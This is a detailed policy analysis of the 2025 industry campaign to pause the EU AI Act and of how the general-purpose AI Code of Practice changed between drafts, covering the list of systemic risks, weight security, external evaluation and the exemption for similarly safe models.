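Companies had reason to think that a campaign might work, because the Commission had itself raised the possibility of delay. In early June, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told national ministers that the EU should keep open the option of delaying parts of the Act if its supporting standards and guidance came late, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that she later promised a decision by late August.

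The Polish government, which chaired the Council of the EU until the end of June, went further. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it drafted proposals that included stopping the clock on laws already passed, as the EU had done with its sustainability rules, and this would have covered the AI Act's enforcement provisions.

Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, was the first head of government to call for a pause. He told parliament it was confusing that the Act should come into force "without there being common standards", according to VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out*. VinciWorks also reported that Czech officials were open to a delay. On 25 June, Kristersson's office confirmed that he would raise the matter with other EU leaders that week, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying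 Measure* (2025).

Kristersson's complaint was about standards, which the drafters did not write. The standards then in preparation were for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as biometrics or the administration of justice, or as a safety component in regulated products. The Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to a timeline by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service. Taken literally, Kristersson's argument was a reason to delay the high-risk rules and had little bearing on the duties the code covers.

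### The founders' letter of 30 June

Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health technology company Kry, drafted a letter within days of Kristersson's statement, which he said had inspired him. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published it on 30 June. The 33 signatories included Anton Osika of the software company Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia, and the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings. Sifted reported close to 30 signatories, and FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause* reported over 30.

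The founders wanted a pause until there was legal clarity, rather than for a fixed period, and they pointed to the delayed code, according to the summary in MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). "A well-calibrated pause does not equate to delay for delay's sake," they wrote.

People close to the letter gave Sifted further reasons. Julia Elf, who had started a new company with Schildt, said that large companies could afford to comply but startups might not have the resources. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia warned that, without a common baseline, each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently.

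Both arguments work better against the high-risk rules than against the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, so uneven enforcement is a real danger. But the Commission alone enforces the general-purpose rules, and the most demanding of them apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. The missing code could still hurt a startup that didn't know what information its model supplier would have to provide, though that problem is narrower than the one Voica described.

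### The chief executives' letter of 3 July

The second letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. It was addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other commissioners.

Press counts of the signatories ranged from 44, in SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), to 49, in Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*. In July 2026 the copy on the initiative's website had 58 names, so some people probably signed after the first reports. Five signed for trade or startup associations and one for the initiative. The other 52 represented companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies.

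No US technology company is on the list. TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* wrongly named Alphabet and Meta among the signatories. The mistake may come from confusion with a separate appeal by the lobby group CCIA Europe. In June its senior vice-president, Daniel Friedlaender, said "we need a pause to get the Act right", according to the news site KFGO.

The chief executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year clock-stop "before key obligations enter into force". They wanted it to cover two sets of rules:

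- **High-risk systems.** These duties were to begin in August 2026. The signatories supported a postponement because the relevant guidelines and standards were still in development.
- **General-purpose models.** These duties were to begin in August 2025, 30 days after the letter. The signatories objected that the "much anticipated" code had yet to appear.

They said both were needed to give companies time to implement the rules and lawmakers time to simplify them. They also complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were holding back European AI companies and the industries that wanted to use AI.

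Few of the signatories were likely to have duties under the code. Mistral, the French developer of large language models, was the most prominent exception, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models, was another. Most of the others would buy models or build on them. Article 53 entitles such companies to information about the models, so the two-year suspension the signatories wanted would also have delayed a benefit to many of them. They were probably more interested in the high-risk rules, which could apply directly to the AI in their products and services.

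### Whether publishing the code answered the letters

Because the campaigners had cited the missing code, the Commission could respond simply by publishing it. After it did so on 10 July, nobody could say that the duties on general-purpose models were about to begin without a code, though companies could still object that they had little time to study it.

Mistral's decision to sign the code after signing the letter is consistent with the view that the missing text had been the obstacle, but there is another possible explanation. The Commission had refused the pause by then, and a company that still wanted two years without the duties would have had good reason to sign once they were certain to begin, since signatories could expect an easier first year. Mistral's decision therefore shows that it could accept the final text, but not that the code had satisfied the letter's demands.

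The length of the delay the chief executives requested suggests that the missing code was not their only concern. On 30 June, Sifted reported that the final draft was due to go to key stakeholders that Wednesday. If the executives had only needed the code, a postponement of several months after publication would have been enough. They asked for two years and wanted lawmakers to use the time to simplify the rules for general-purpose models as well. The code could not do that, because the drafters had no power to change the Act. CCIA Europe was still asking for more time on the day the code came out, and in the 2026 negotiations some in industry still wanted a pause that covered general-purpose models.

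Publishing the code removed the campaign's most specific argument but not its general complaint about regulation. That was probably enough for the Commission, which mainly had to keep hesitant governments from concluding that the law was unworkable. A finished code helped with that even if the signatories were still unhappy.

The letters put pressure on the drafters' timetable more than on their wording. The chief executives did not object to any measure in the code, and their letter did not include the "detailed proposals" for simplification that they said they had. Providers had also seen the revised safety rules by 24 June, before either letter appeared. Any particular change in the final text is therefore hard to attribute to the letters, although the wider campaign gave the drafters another reason to prefer a short and simple code. The campaign also made further delay dangerous for the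 drafters, because missing the 2 August deadline would have proved their opponents right.

### The Commission's refusal and the grace period

On 4 July, the day after the chief executives' letter, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the European Commission would decide. According to the Commission's transcript, its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no stop the clock." He also ruled out a grace period or a pause, and explained that the deadlines were part of a legal text. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) described this as a rejection of pressure from companies and several EU countries.

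Regnier's reason was correct but incomplete. The Commission cannot suspend a law, because only the European Parliament and the Council can amend it. But they need a proposal from the Commission, which chose not to make one. A proposal would also have come very late, since the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin in 29 days and the sustainability clock-stop had taken about seven weeks from proposal to adoption.

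Regnier's statement that there was no grace period needs more qualification, because the Act already included one. Duties for providers of general-purpose models would begin in August 2025, but the penalties that took effect that month did not cover those providers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) had pointed this out two days before he spoke. Regnier presumably meant that the duties would start on time.

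He was also more flexible about the code than about the law. IAPP reported that when he ruled out a pause, he indicated that the Commission was still considering delaying the code's implementation until the end of 2025. Under such a delay, providers would still have had to comply with Articles 53 and 55 from August, as the law required, but signatories would have had until the end of the year to implement the code's measures.

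The Commission eventually offered signatories a full year of leniency while they put the commitments into practice. Only companies that signed got this time for "reasonable implementation", which was some of what the chief executives wanted. No fines were possible that year anyway, so the offer mainly reassured companies that they would not get into trouble for signing a long list of commitments they could not meet within three weeks.

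Lawmakers had set the dates and postponed the fines in 2024, and the Commission chose not to propose a pause and offered the leniency. The drafters, who made none of these decisions, could influence the calendar only by finishing the code, and could make early compliance easier only by asking for less in it. The grace period probably reduced the pressure on them to ask for less. A company worried about the short notice could now sign a demanding text and comply with it gradually, so the drafters did not have to weaken a measure just because it would take months to introduce.

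### The civil society reply of 9 July

Five days after Regnier's statement, opponents of a delay published their own letter. Four organisations wrote it: ECNL, which works on civil society law; the digital rights groups CDT Europe and EDRi; and the European consumer organisation BEUC. ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) counted more than 50 signatories, and EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) counted 52 organisations, experts and academics. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* counted 43 associations, probably because it left out the individuals.

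The groups wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners even though the Commission had already refused a pause. The groups were looking ahead to the digital omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission was planning to simplify several digital laws.

EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the Act and singled out the "growing pressure" for a clock-stop.

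They also blamed industry for the late standards. Companies help write European standards, and if they had contributed to the delay, they had a weaker case for postponing the high-risk rules. This argument does not apply to the code, which companies did not write.

### Which dates the Digital Omnibus moved

The campaign for a pause continued after August 2025 but shifted its focus to high-risk systems. Denmark then chaired the Council. In October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called a pause legitimate because the standards for those systems were late, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. The European Commission put forward its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November.

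Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
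| High-risk systems in listed sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems therefore got a delay of 16 or 12 months, less than the two years the chief executives had wanted, and general-purpose models got no delay. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market and to fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

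Lawmakers justified the new dates by citing the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Neither reason applied to general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises and for which the code already existed. The drafters finished only ten weeks late, whereas the standardisation bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, according to Marcelin.

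Timing is another possible explanation. When the Commission made its proposal, the duties for general-purpose models had already applied for more than three months and many providers had signed the code, so a pause would have meant withdrawing rules in force. Nationality may also have mattered, since the high-risk rules affect far more European companies, while most of the leading model developers are American. The recitals don't support this last explanation, but lawmakers would have had little reason to state it there.

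The finished code was thus probably necessary to keep the original dates, but it is unclear whether it was enough. If the drafters had failed to deliver in July, the Commission could have written common rules itself or added general-purpose models to the omnibus.

The postponement satisfied neither side completely. Civil society groups opposed it in a 2026 appeal, Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which cited their letter of the previous July. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act still demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On her account, the EU had gained time but had not carried out the simplification that the chief executives wanted the time for.

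## Which risks companies must assess

The founders and chief executives who wanted a pause argued about when the duties would begin. Members of the European Parliament had started arguing in March about which dangers a provider must look for in its most capable models. Under the final text, a provider writes scenarios, runs tests and sets limits only for the systemic risks it has identified, so much of the code's safety chapter depends on which risks those are.

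The drafters revised the list of risks in every version. The clearest example is large-scale discrimination, which every provider in the top tier had to assess under the first two drafts. Under the final text, each provider determines for itself whether its model poses such a risk.

### Discrimination in the four versions

The first draft, of November 2024, listed six systemic risks. One was large-scale discrimination, which the drafters described in a single line as illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The digital rights group CDT (2024) considered this too narrow. It feared that the word "large-scale" would lead companies to neglect harm to small minorities, and it objected to "illegal" because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to AI models.

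The drafters kept both words in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024. They now attributed the risk to a model's "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave, as distinct from what it can do. Their two examples were automated systems that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people and applications that inherit a discriminatory pattern from the underlying model. They excluded lawful expression and deliberate misuse.

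In the third draft, the drafters cut the list to four risks and moved "risk to non-discrimination" to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". In a note published by the European Commission, they said they had done this to focus on risks specific to the models' high-impact capabilities. They still considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules on AI systems and EU laws on data protection and online platforms.

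The measure required providers to select for assessment any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. That was somewhat stricter than critics suggested when they called the new status voluntary. But they had good reason for their reading, because the drafters also wrote of additional risks "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate".

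The final text, the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), has a fuller procedure. Measure 2.1 gives providers two routes to their list of systemic risks. The first has three steps:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. Appendix 1.1 sets out five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that providers "will draw upon", and non-discrimination is one of them.
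2. The provider analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.2 names three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources, including "discriminatory bias".
3. The provider decides which of these risks are systemic.

Under the second route, signatories of the safety chapter have no such choice and must all assess the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, but must assess it in full only if the provider concludes that the risk is systemic.

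| Version | Risks every provider had to assess | Status of discrimination | Status of disinformation and election interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Systemic risk | Systemic risk; both named under persuasion and manipulation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale, harmful manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination | Systemic risk, excluding deliberate misuse | Election interference named under manipulation; disinformation no longer named |
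| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | For potential consideration | Democratic processes and false content for potential consideration |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Example that providers must draw upon when compiling their own list | Threats to democratic processes named under manipulation; false content an example to draw upon |

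### Disinformation and election interference

These two risks ended up closer to their original form. In the first draft, persuasion and manipulation covered disinformation, misinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. The second draft dropped the word "disinformation", as Meyer noticed, but kept large-scale election interference as an example of harmful manipulation.

The drafters kept manipulation on the list in the third draft but defined it more narrowly, as a model leading people, particularly over a long exchange, into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. The definition no longer mentioned elections. In the final text, they extended it to cover beliefs as well as behaviour and the targeting of "large populations", and added that manipulation capabilities could undermine democratic processes.

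A provider must assess whether its model could help someone run a persuasion campaign before an election. Unintentional falsehoods, such as a chatbot giving thousands of voters the wrong polling date, instead fall under "false content", and the provider must decide whether that risk is systemic.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

The dispute was about one phrase in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which says the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the definition also lists negative effects on fundamental rights among the harms that can make a risk significant.

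On a narrow reading, providers must assess harm to fundamental rights only if it arises from capabilities found at the frontier. On a broad reading, the provider of a top-tier model must assess any serious harm to fundamental rights that the model could spread at scale.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If every large-scale harm to rights counted, the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would add almost nothing. Language models showed bias long before anyone trained one with 10^25 FLOP, so it is hard to call bias specific to those capabilities. The Act mentions discrimination in a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading, since discrimination usually causes harm when someone uses a model to make decisions about people, and the company that built that system knows more about the setting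 than the model's provider does.

The drafters of the safety chapter still held the narrow view in July. In a statement accompanying the final text, they said the "core component" of the definition was that a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. They also asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to such risks.

### The negotiators' letter and Schaake's reply

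Eight of the Act's negotiators set out the broad reading in a letter to Virkkunen on 25 March, two weeks after the third draft. Benifei signed first. The other signatories were Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council, and six current or former members of the European Parliament: Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune from the centre-right, Petar Vitanov from the Socialists and Democrats, Svenja Hahn from the liberals, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky from the Greens.

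They accused the drafters of confusing the question of which models belong in the top tier with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. They argued that capabilities matter for the first question, but that the Act already settles the second by requiring providers to assess risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a very large platform must assess a broad set of risks once the Commission has designated it. They also cited the recital, which mentions discrimination, disinformation and effects on democratic processes. Making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the negotiators, they wrote.

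They argued on constitutional grounds that only the EU legislature may decide a law's essential rules, so a code of practice could not narrow what the legislature had agreed. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary. Van Sparrentak objected more bluntly on social media to a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", according to DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*.

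The best support for the lawmakers' reading is Article 51, which lets the Commission place a model in the top tier because its impact, rather than its capabilities, is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. If only frontier capabilities could create systemic risks, the provider of such a model might have very little to assess. The weakest part of the lawmakers' case is that they did not explain the purpose of the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

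CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) tried to show that bias qualifies even under the narrow reading. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This is evidence that some bias grows with capability, but not that it is specific to the frontier. The final text treats specificity as essential and growth with capabilities as only a "contributing" characteristic.

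CDT was more persuasive about the other laws the drafters relied on. The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to systems, and a system built on a biased model may not count as high-risk. Even if it does, its builder must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, and the builder usually can't retrain someone else's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights. The third draft required model providers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share this documentation with the companies building on their models.

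The gap has since widened, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules on which the drafters had relied, including those for AI used in recruitment.

Schaake replied publicly on 27 March. She told Meyer that the letter was strong on the law's scope, noted its suggestions for improving the code's language, and promised further discussion with all sides before the text was final. She did not defend the narrow reading or promise to restore the deleted risks. Benifei was more hopeful after he and other negotiators met the AI Office on the day of the letter. He thought officials had considered their points and that there was "space for improvement". The Commission withheld judgement until it had the final draft.

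In *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others also asked Virkkunen to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the mandatory list. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

### What the drafters restored

The critics got part of what they wanted. The drafters removed the label "for potential consideration", and providers must now consider all five types of risk, even if they don't already foresee a problem. Providers must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the independent scientists who advise it, so officials can raise discrimination with a company that has overlooked it. The drafters added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights"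 to the possible sources of risk, and the wider definition of manipulation brought threats to democracy back into the mandatory part of the code.

The drafters did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list or add privacy, child sexual abuse material or intimate images. They also kept the test that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which lawmakers had objected to most. A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk still has more freedom than it does with the four specified risks. It must define measurable risk tiers for those four, based on what the model can do, but may use other criteria for discrimination if tiers are unsuitable.

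### A biased model under each version

Suppose a provider is about to release a model in the top tier. In the provider's tests, the model scores otherwise identical job applications lower when the applicant has a North African name. Employers across Europe are likely to use it for recruitment.

The first draft would have required the provider to assess and mitigate large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, even without the worrying test result.

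The second draft would have led to the same outcome but required more documentation. Automated recruitment fits the draft's example of high-stakes decisions, and discrimination by ethnic origin in hiring is illegal in the EU. The provider would have had to define tiers for this risk, including an unacceptable one, and explain the safeguards for each. If the only problem had been that a racist employer could instruct the model to reject certain applicants, the exclusion for deliberate misuse would have applied.

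Under the third draft, the test result would have made harm foreseeable, but the provider would still have had to decide whether the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. If its older and smaller models had the same bias, it could have concluded that the risk was not specific to those capabilities and stopped assessing it, recording its selection of risks in its report to the AI Office. Outside assessors would not have had to question the omission because, as CDT pointed out, they had to examine only the risks the provider had identified.

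The provider would have had a much weaker case for leaving the risk out if the bias had depended on a new ability. An example would be a model that could work out applicants' origins from subtle patterns in their writing, even with the names removed, when no earlier model could.

Under the final text, the provider must consider non-discrimination when it compiles its list, and then analyse the bias as a possible source of systemic risk. The same test applies as in the third draft, and the provider can still conclude that the risk from a long-familiar kind of bias is not systemic. But it must be able to show the AI Office how it made its key decisions. If it finds the risk systemic, it must develop scenarios, run evaluations and establish that the risk is acceptable before it releases the model.

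A provider that leaves discrimination off its list of risks must still send an initial incident report if its model's involvement leads to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of that involvement. Reporting helps the authorities respond to harm but does little to prevent it.

### A concession with an uncertain cause

The drafters made a concession to providers on discrimination between the second draft and the final code. Companies had complained that the code was too prescriptive, and the drafters replaced a fixed duty to assess discrimination with a judgement that each company makes about its own model. They conceded little on election interference, because manipulation of large populations is still on the mandatory list. There is no clear evidence that any company specifically asked for discrimination to be removed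 from that list.

The US Mission's letter cannot explain the deletion, which came a month earlier. Benifei suspected broader American pressure, and Vance gave his Paris speech before the third draft came out. The wish to have companies sign the code is a likelier influence. *Civil society's urgent warning* cites an explainer on the drafters' website, which argued that the change would make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. A list of risks modelled on those frameworks would naturally have the same gaps.

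The legal doubts were older, however. The second draft came out in December, a month before President Trump took office, and its first consideration for choosing risks was already whether they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI Office had added a box warning that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign. But the drafters had kept discrimination on the list in December despite applying that consideration, so something changed their minds over the following weeks. It could have been the written comments, legal advice from the AI Office, the prospect of providers refusing to sign, or some combination of these. The drafters defended the narrow reading in July, when they had finished the text, which suggests that they had come to believe it and were not just using it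 to win signatures.

The partial reversal between March and July is easier to explain. Lawmakers and civil society groups had asked for stronger treatment of fundamental rights and democracy, while providers had little reason to want it. The lawmakers' letter, which also urged the Commission to reject a code without it, probably contributed to the change, although the drafters kept the test the lawmakers had objected to most.

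The AI Office could still change how that test works in practice. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter according to the Office's guidance, so if the Office adopted the lawmakers' view of systemic risk, many providers would have to assess discrimination even if the code stayed the same.

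## What else changed between March and July

By March the drafters had removed discrimination from the list of risks that every top-tier provider must assess. Between the third draft and the final text, they loosened several safety duties, mainly for models that closely resemble an earlier one, and reduced what companies must publish. But they also brought back a six-monthly report to the AI Office, lengthened some record-keeping periods and made most of the copyright rules firmer.

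### A shorter code

Two of the most visible cuts are weak evidence of what the drafters gave up in these four months. They had removed the key performance indicators in an earlier round, so the third draft no longer contained them. The number of safety commitments then fell from 16 to 10, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's comparison, points out that this was mostly consolidation. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment on notifying the AI Office, while the final text puts each notification next to the document it concerns.

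The number of measures under the safety commitments fell from 62 to 32, partly because the drafters moved technical detail into appendices that signatories must also follow. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures across all three chapters. Companies had asked the drafters to merge overlapping commitments, but the drafters had also admitted in March that their text lacked clarity. Merging commitments is a concession only if it weakens or removes a duty.

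The final text weakened a few of the third draft's commitments. In the third draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. In the final text, this is only one example of what a "healthy risk culture" might look like. The EU's whistleblower directive still protects many of these workers, but the drafters had added the promise partly because stakeholders worried that the directive did not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees. The third draft also required larger companies to share their evaluation tools and best practices with others, while the final text only recognises the advantages of sharing.

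The table compares the main changes outside the list of risks.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | A goal that each provider defines, within limits | Partly loosened |
| External evaluation before release | Required, with two exceptions | Required, with the same two exceptions | Kept, but narrower in scope |
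| Models similar to an earlier one | Benchmark scores "all lower or equal" | "Minor increases in capabilities" allowed if the risk is not materially greater | Loosened |
| Early assessment of a new model for the AI Office | Within four weeks of notification | None | Loosened |
| Updates to the report on a model | After a material change | Also every six months for the most capable models | Tightened |
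| Publication of safety documents | "where necessary" | "If and insofar as necessary", in summary, with a new exemption | Loosened |
| Records of serious incidents | 36 months | Five years | Tightened |
| Extra information for downstream companies | "in a timely manner" | On request, within 14 days | Firmer deadline, narrower duty |
| Piracy websites | "make reasonable efforts to exclude" | "to exclude" | Tightened |
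| Training data crawled by others | "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | None | Loosened |

### Security against theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for protecting weights. The third level, SL3, is meant to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups. The third draft of the code required every signatory to reach SL3. Signatories that could reasonably foresee more capable attackers also had to aim for SL4.

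In the AI Office's final text, each provider instead defines its own "Security Goal", which states whom its security is meant to keep out. As Freshfields notes, SL3 is no longer a baseline and the RAND report is now only an optional reference point. Providers can't choose freely, though, because the goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these external attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

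The drafters also made the individual safeguards more binding. The third draft listed measures such as encryption, background checks and limits on physical access as "illustrative examples" of how to reach SL3. The final text makes them the default. A provider that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the choice to the AI Office.

The drafters dropped a named external standard, which had made it easier to compare companies, and the explicit step up to SL4. They also dropped the third draft's protection for "associated assets" such as training code and algorithmic insights. This may be because Article 55 of the Act requires cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but does not mention the know-how behind them. The drafters also added an exemption for any model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can already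 download, since guarding such a model closely would achieve little when a better one is freely available.

The change to the security measures was a partial concession, and its cause is hard to establish. After the second draft, stakeholders complained that the measures were too prescriptive. According to their notes in the European Commission's third draft, the drafters responded by adopting SL3 as a goal and letting companies choose how to reach it. The US Mission's request in April for a less prescriptive code could also explain the removal of SL3. But drafters who wanted only to satisfy that request probably would not have turned the illustrative safeguards into defaults.

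### Outside evaluators

Companies objected to mandatory external evaluation more than to almost any other safety measure. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in March that industry bodies were particularly concerned about the "burdensome" external assessments. These bodies argued that the Act did not require such assessments, which was reasonable because a recital lets providers test their models either internally or externally. Some in the industry wanted the code to encourage external assessment without requiring it.

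The drafters kept the requirement. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified evaluators who are independent of the company test it for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer.** It poses no materially greater risk than a model already assessed.
- **The provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

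Both exceptions were already in the third draft, so the pressure in the spring did not produce them. The third draft had suggested a call of at least two weeks as an example of an adequate search, and the later example was more demanding.

The second exception matters because few organisations can do these evaluations. Stakeholders had told the drafters that the field was too immature to support a general requirement, so in March the drafters postponed it to 2 November 2025. The final text has no such date, though the Commission's leniency in the first year made a separate delay less necessary. A provider that finds no evaluator must count the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it chooses how much weight to give that uncertainty.

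The July version required less of outside assessors. In March they had to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but in July only the evaluations remained. An outside evaluator might test how much a model helps a novice with the steps of making a pathogen, but no longer has to judge whether the company considered the right scenarios or reached a sound conclusion about the overall risk. This is a modest concession to the companies that had opposed outside assessment, although the shortage of assessors could have led the drafters to make the same change.

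After release, a signatory must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. The drafters strengthened this duty by adding access to the model's chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering. But they exempted similarly safe or safer models from this duty too. They also extended the time a provider can delay publication of an evaluator's findings, from 30 days in the March draft to 30 business days, about six weeks.

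The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had criticised much of the third draft as diluted, welcomed a change that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from external assessment. The drafters kept most of what the institute had praised, so this is one of the clearest cases in which they resisted a specific demand from industry.

### When a model counts as similarly safe or safer

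The first exception depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as the reference even if it was never assessed under the code. A later model can serve only if it has completed the code's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report. In both cases, the provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

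The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for those relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
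3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The provider must allow a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Suppose a company has assessed and released Model A, and now wants to release Model B, which is cheaper to run. B scores 71 on a test of general ability, against 72 for A. Both score 40 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and B scores 33 on a hacking test, against 35 for A. The company has kept the same safeguards and expects customers to use B in the same way.

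B meets the conditions for weapons and cyber offence, so the company can release it without hiring outside evaluators for those risks or giving researchers free access to study them. If B also qualifies for every other risk the company has identified, the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on B or update the report every six months. It must still identify B's risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office why B qualifies.

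Now suppose the company also connects B to software that can order laboratory supplies. B's scores are the same, but it might now help someone obtain dangerous materials as well as explain how to use them. This scenario is materially different, so B fails the first condition for weapons. The company has to look for outside evaluators for that risk, but it may still be able to skip them for cyber offence.

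If B scored 41 on the biology test, a one-point improvement, it would have failed the third draft's condition for skipping external assessment, which required all relevant scores to be equal or lower. Under the final text, the company can disregard the extra point if it concludes that the risk is not materially greater. The third draft also required the new model to have no additional capabilities or modalities (kinds of input and output, such as images). Now a new capability matters only if it could materially increase the risk.

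In March the drafters wrote that too broad a definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback. Under the March draft, a provider could reuse an earlier model's risk analysis only for a model derived directly from it, for instance by fine-tuning. The final text has no such requirement, so a provider can compare two models that it trained separately.

Small increases in capability could also add up. If Model B completes the code's risk assessment, it can apparently become the reference for Model C, which may be slightly more capable again. After several releases, the latest model could differ considerably from the last one outsiders tested. The third condition gives the AI Office grounds to object, but the Office would have to notice the trend from the companies' reports. If a reference model loses its status, for example because it turns out to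 be dangerous, a safeguard the drafters added gives the provider six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Some exemption of this kind would have made sense without any pressure, because companies often release several versions of a model, and testing each one from scratch would take scarce evaluators away from more dangerous systems. But the looser test for small improvements is a concession to the general complaint that the code was too burdensome. The drafters said that "some stakeholder's feedback" had prompted part of the exemption in March, but did not name the source.

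### What the AI Office learns and when

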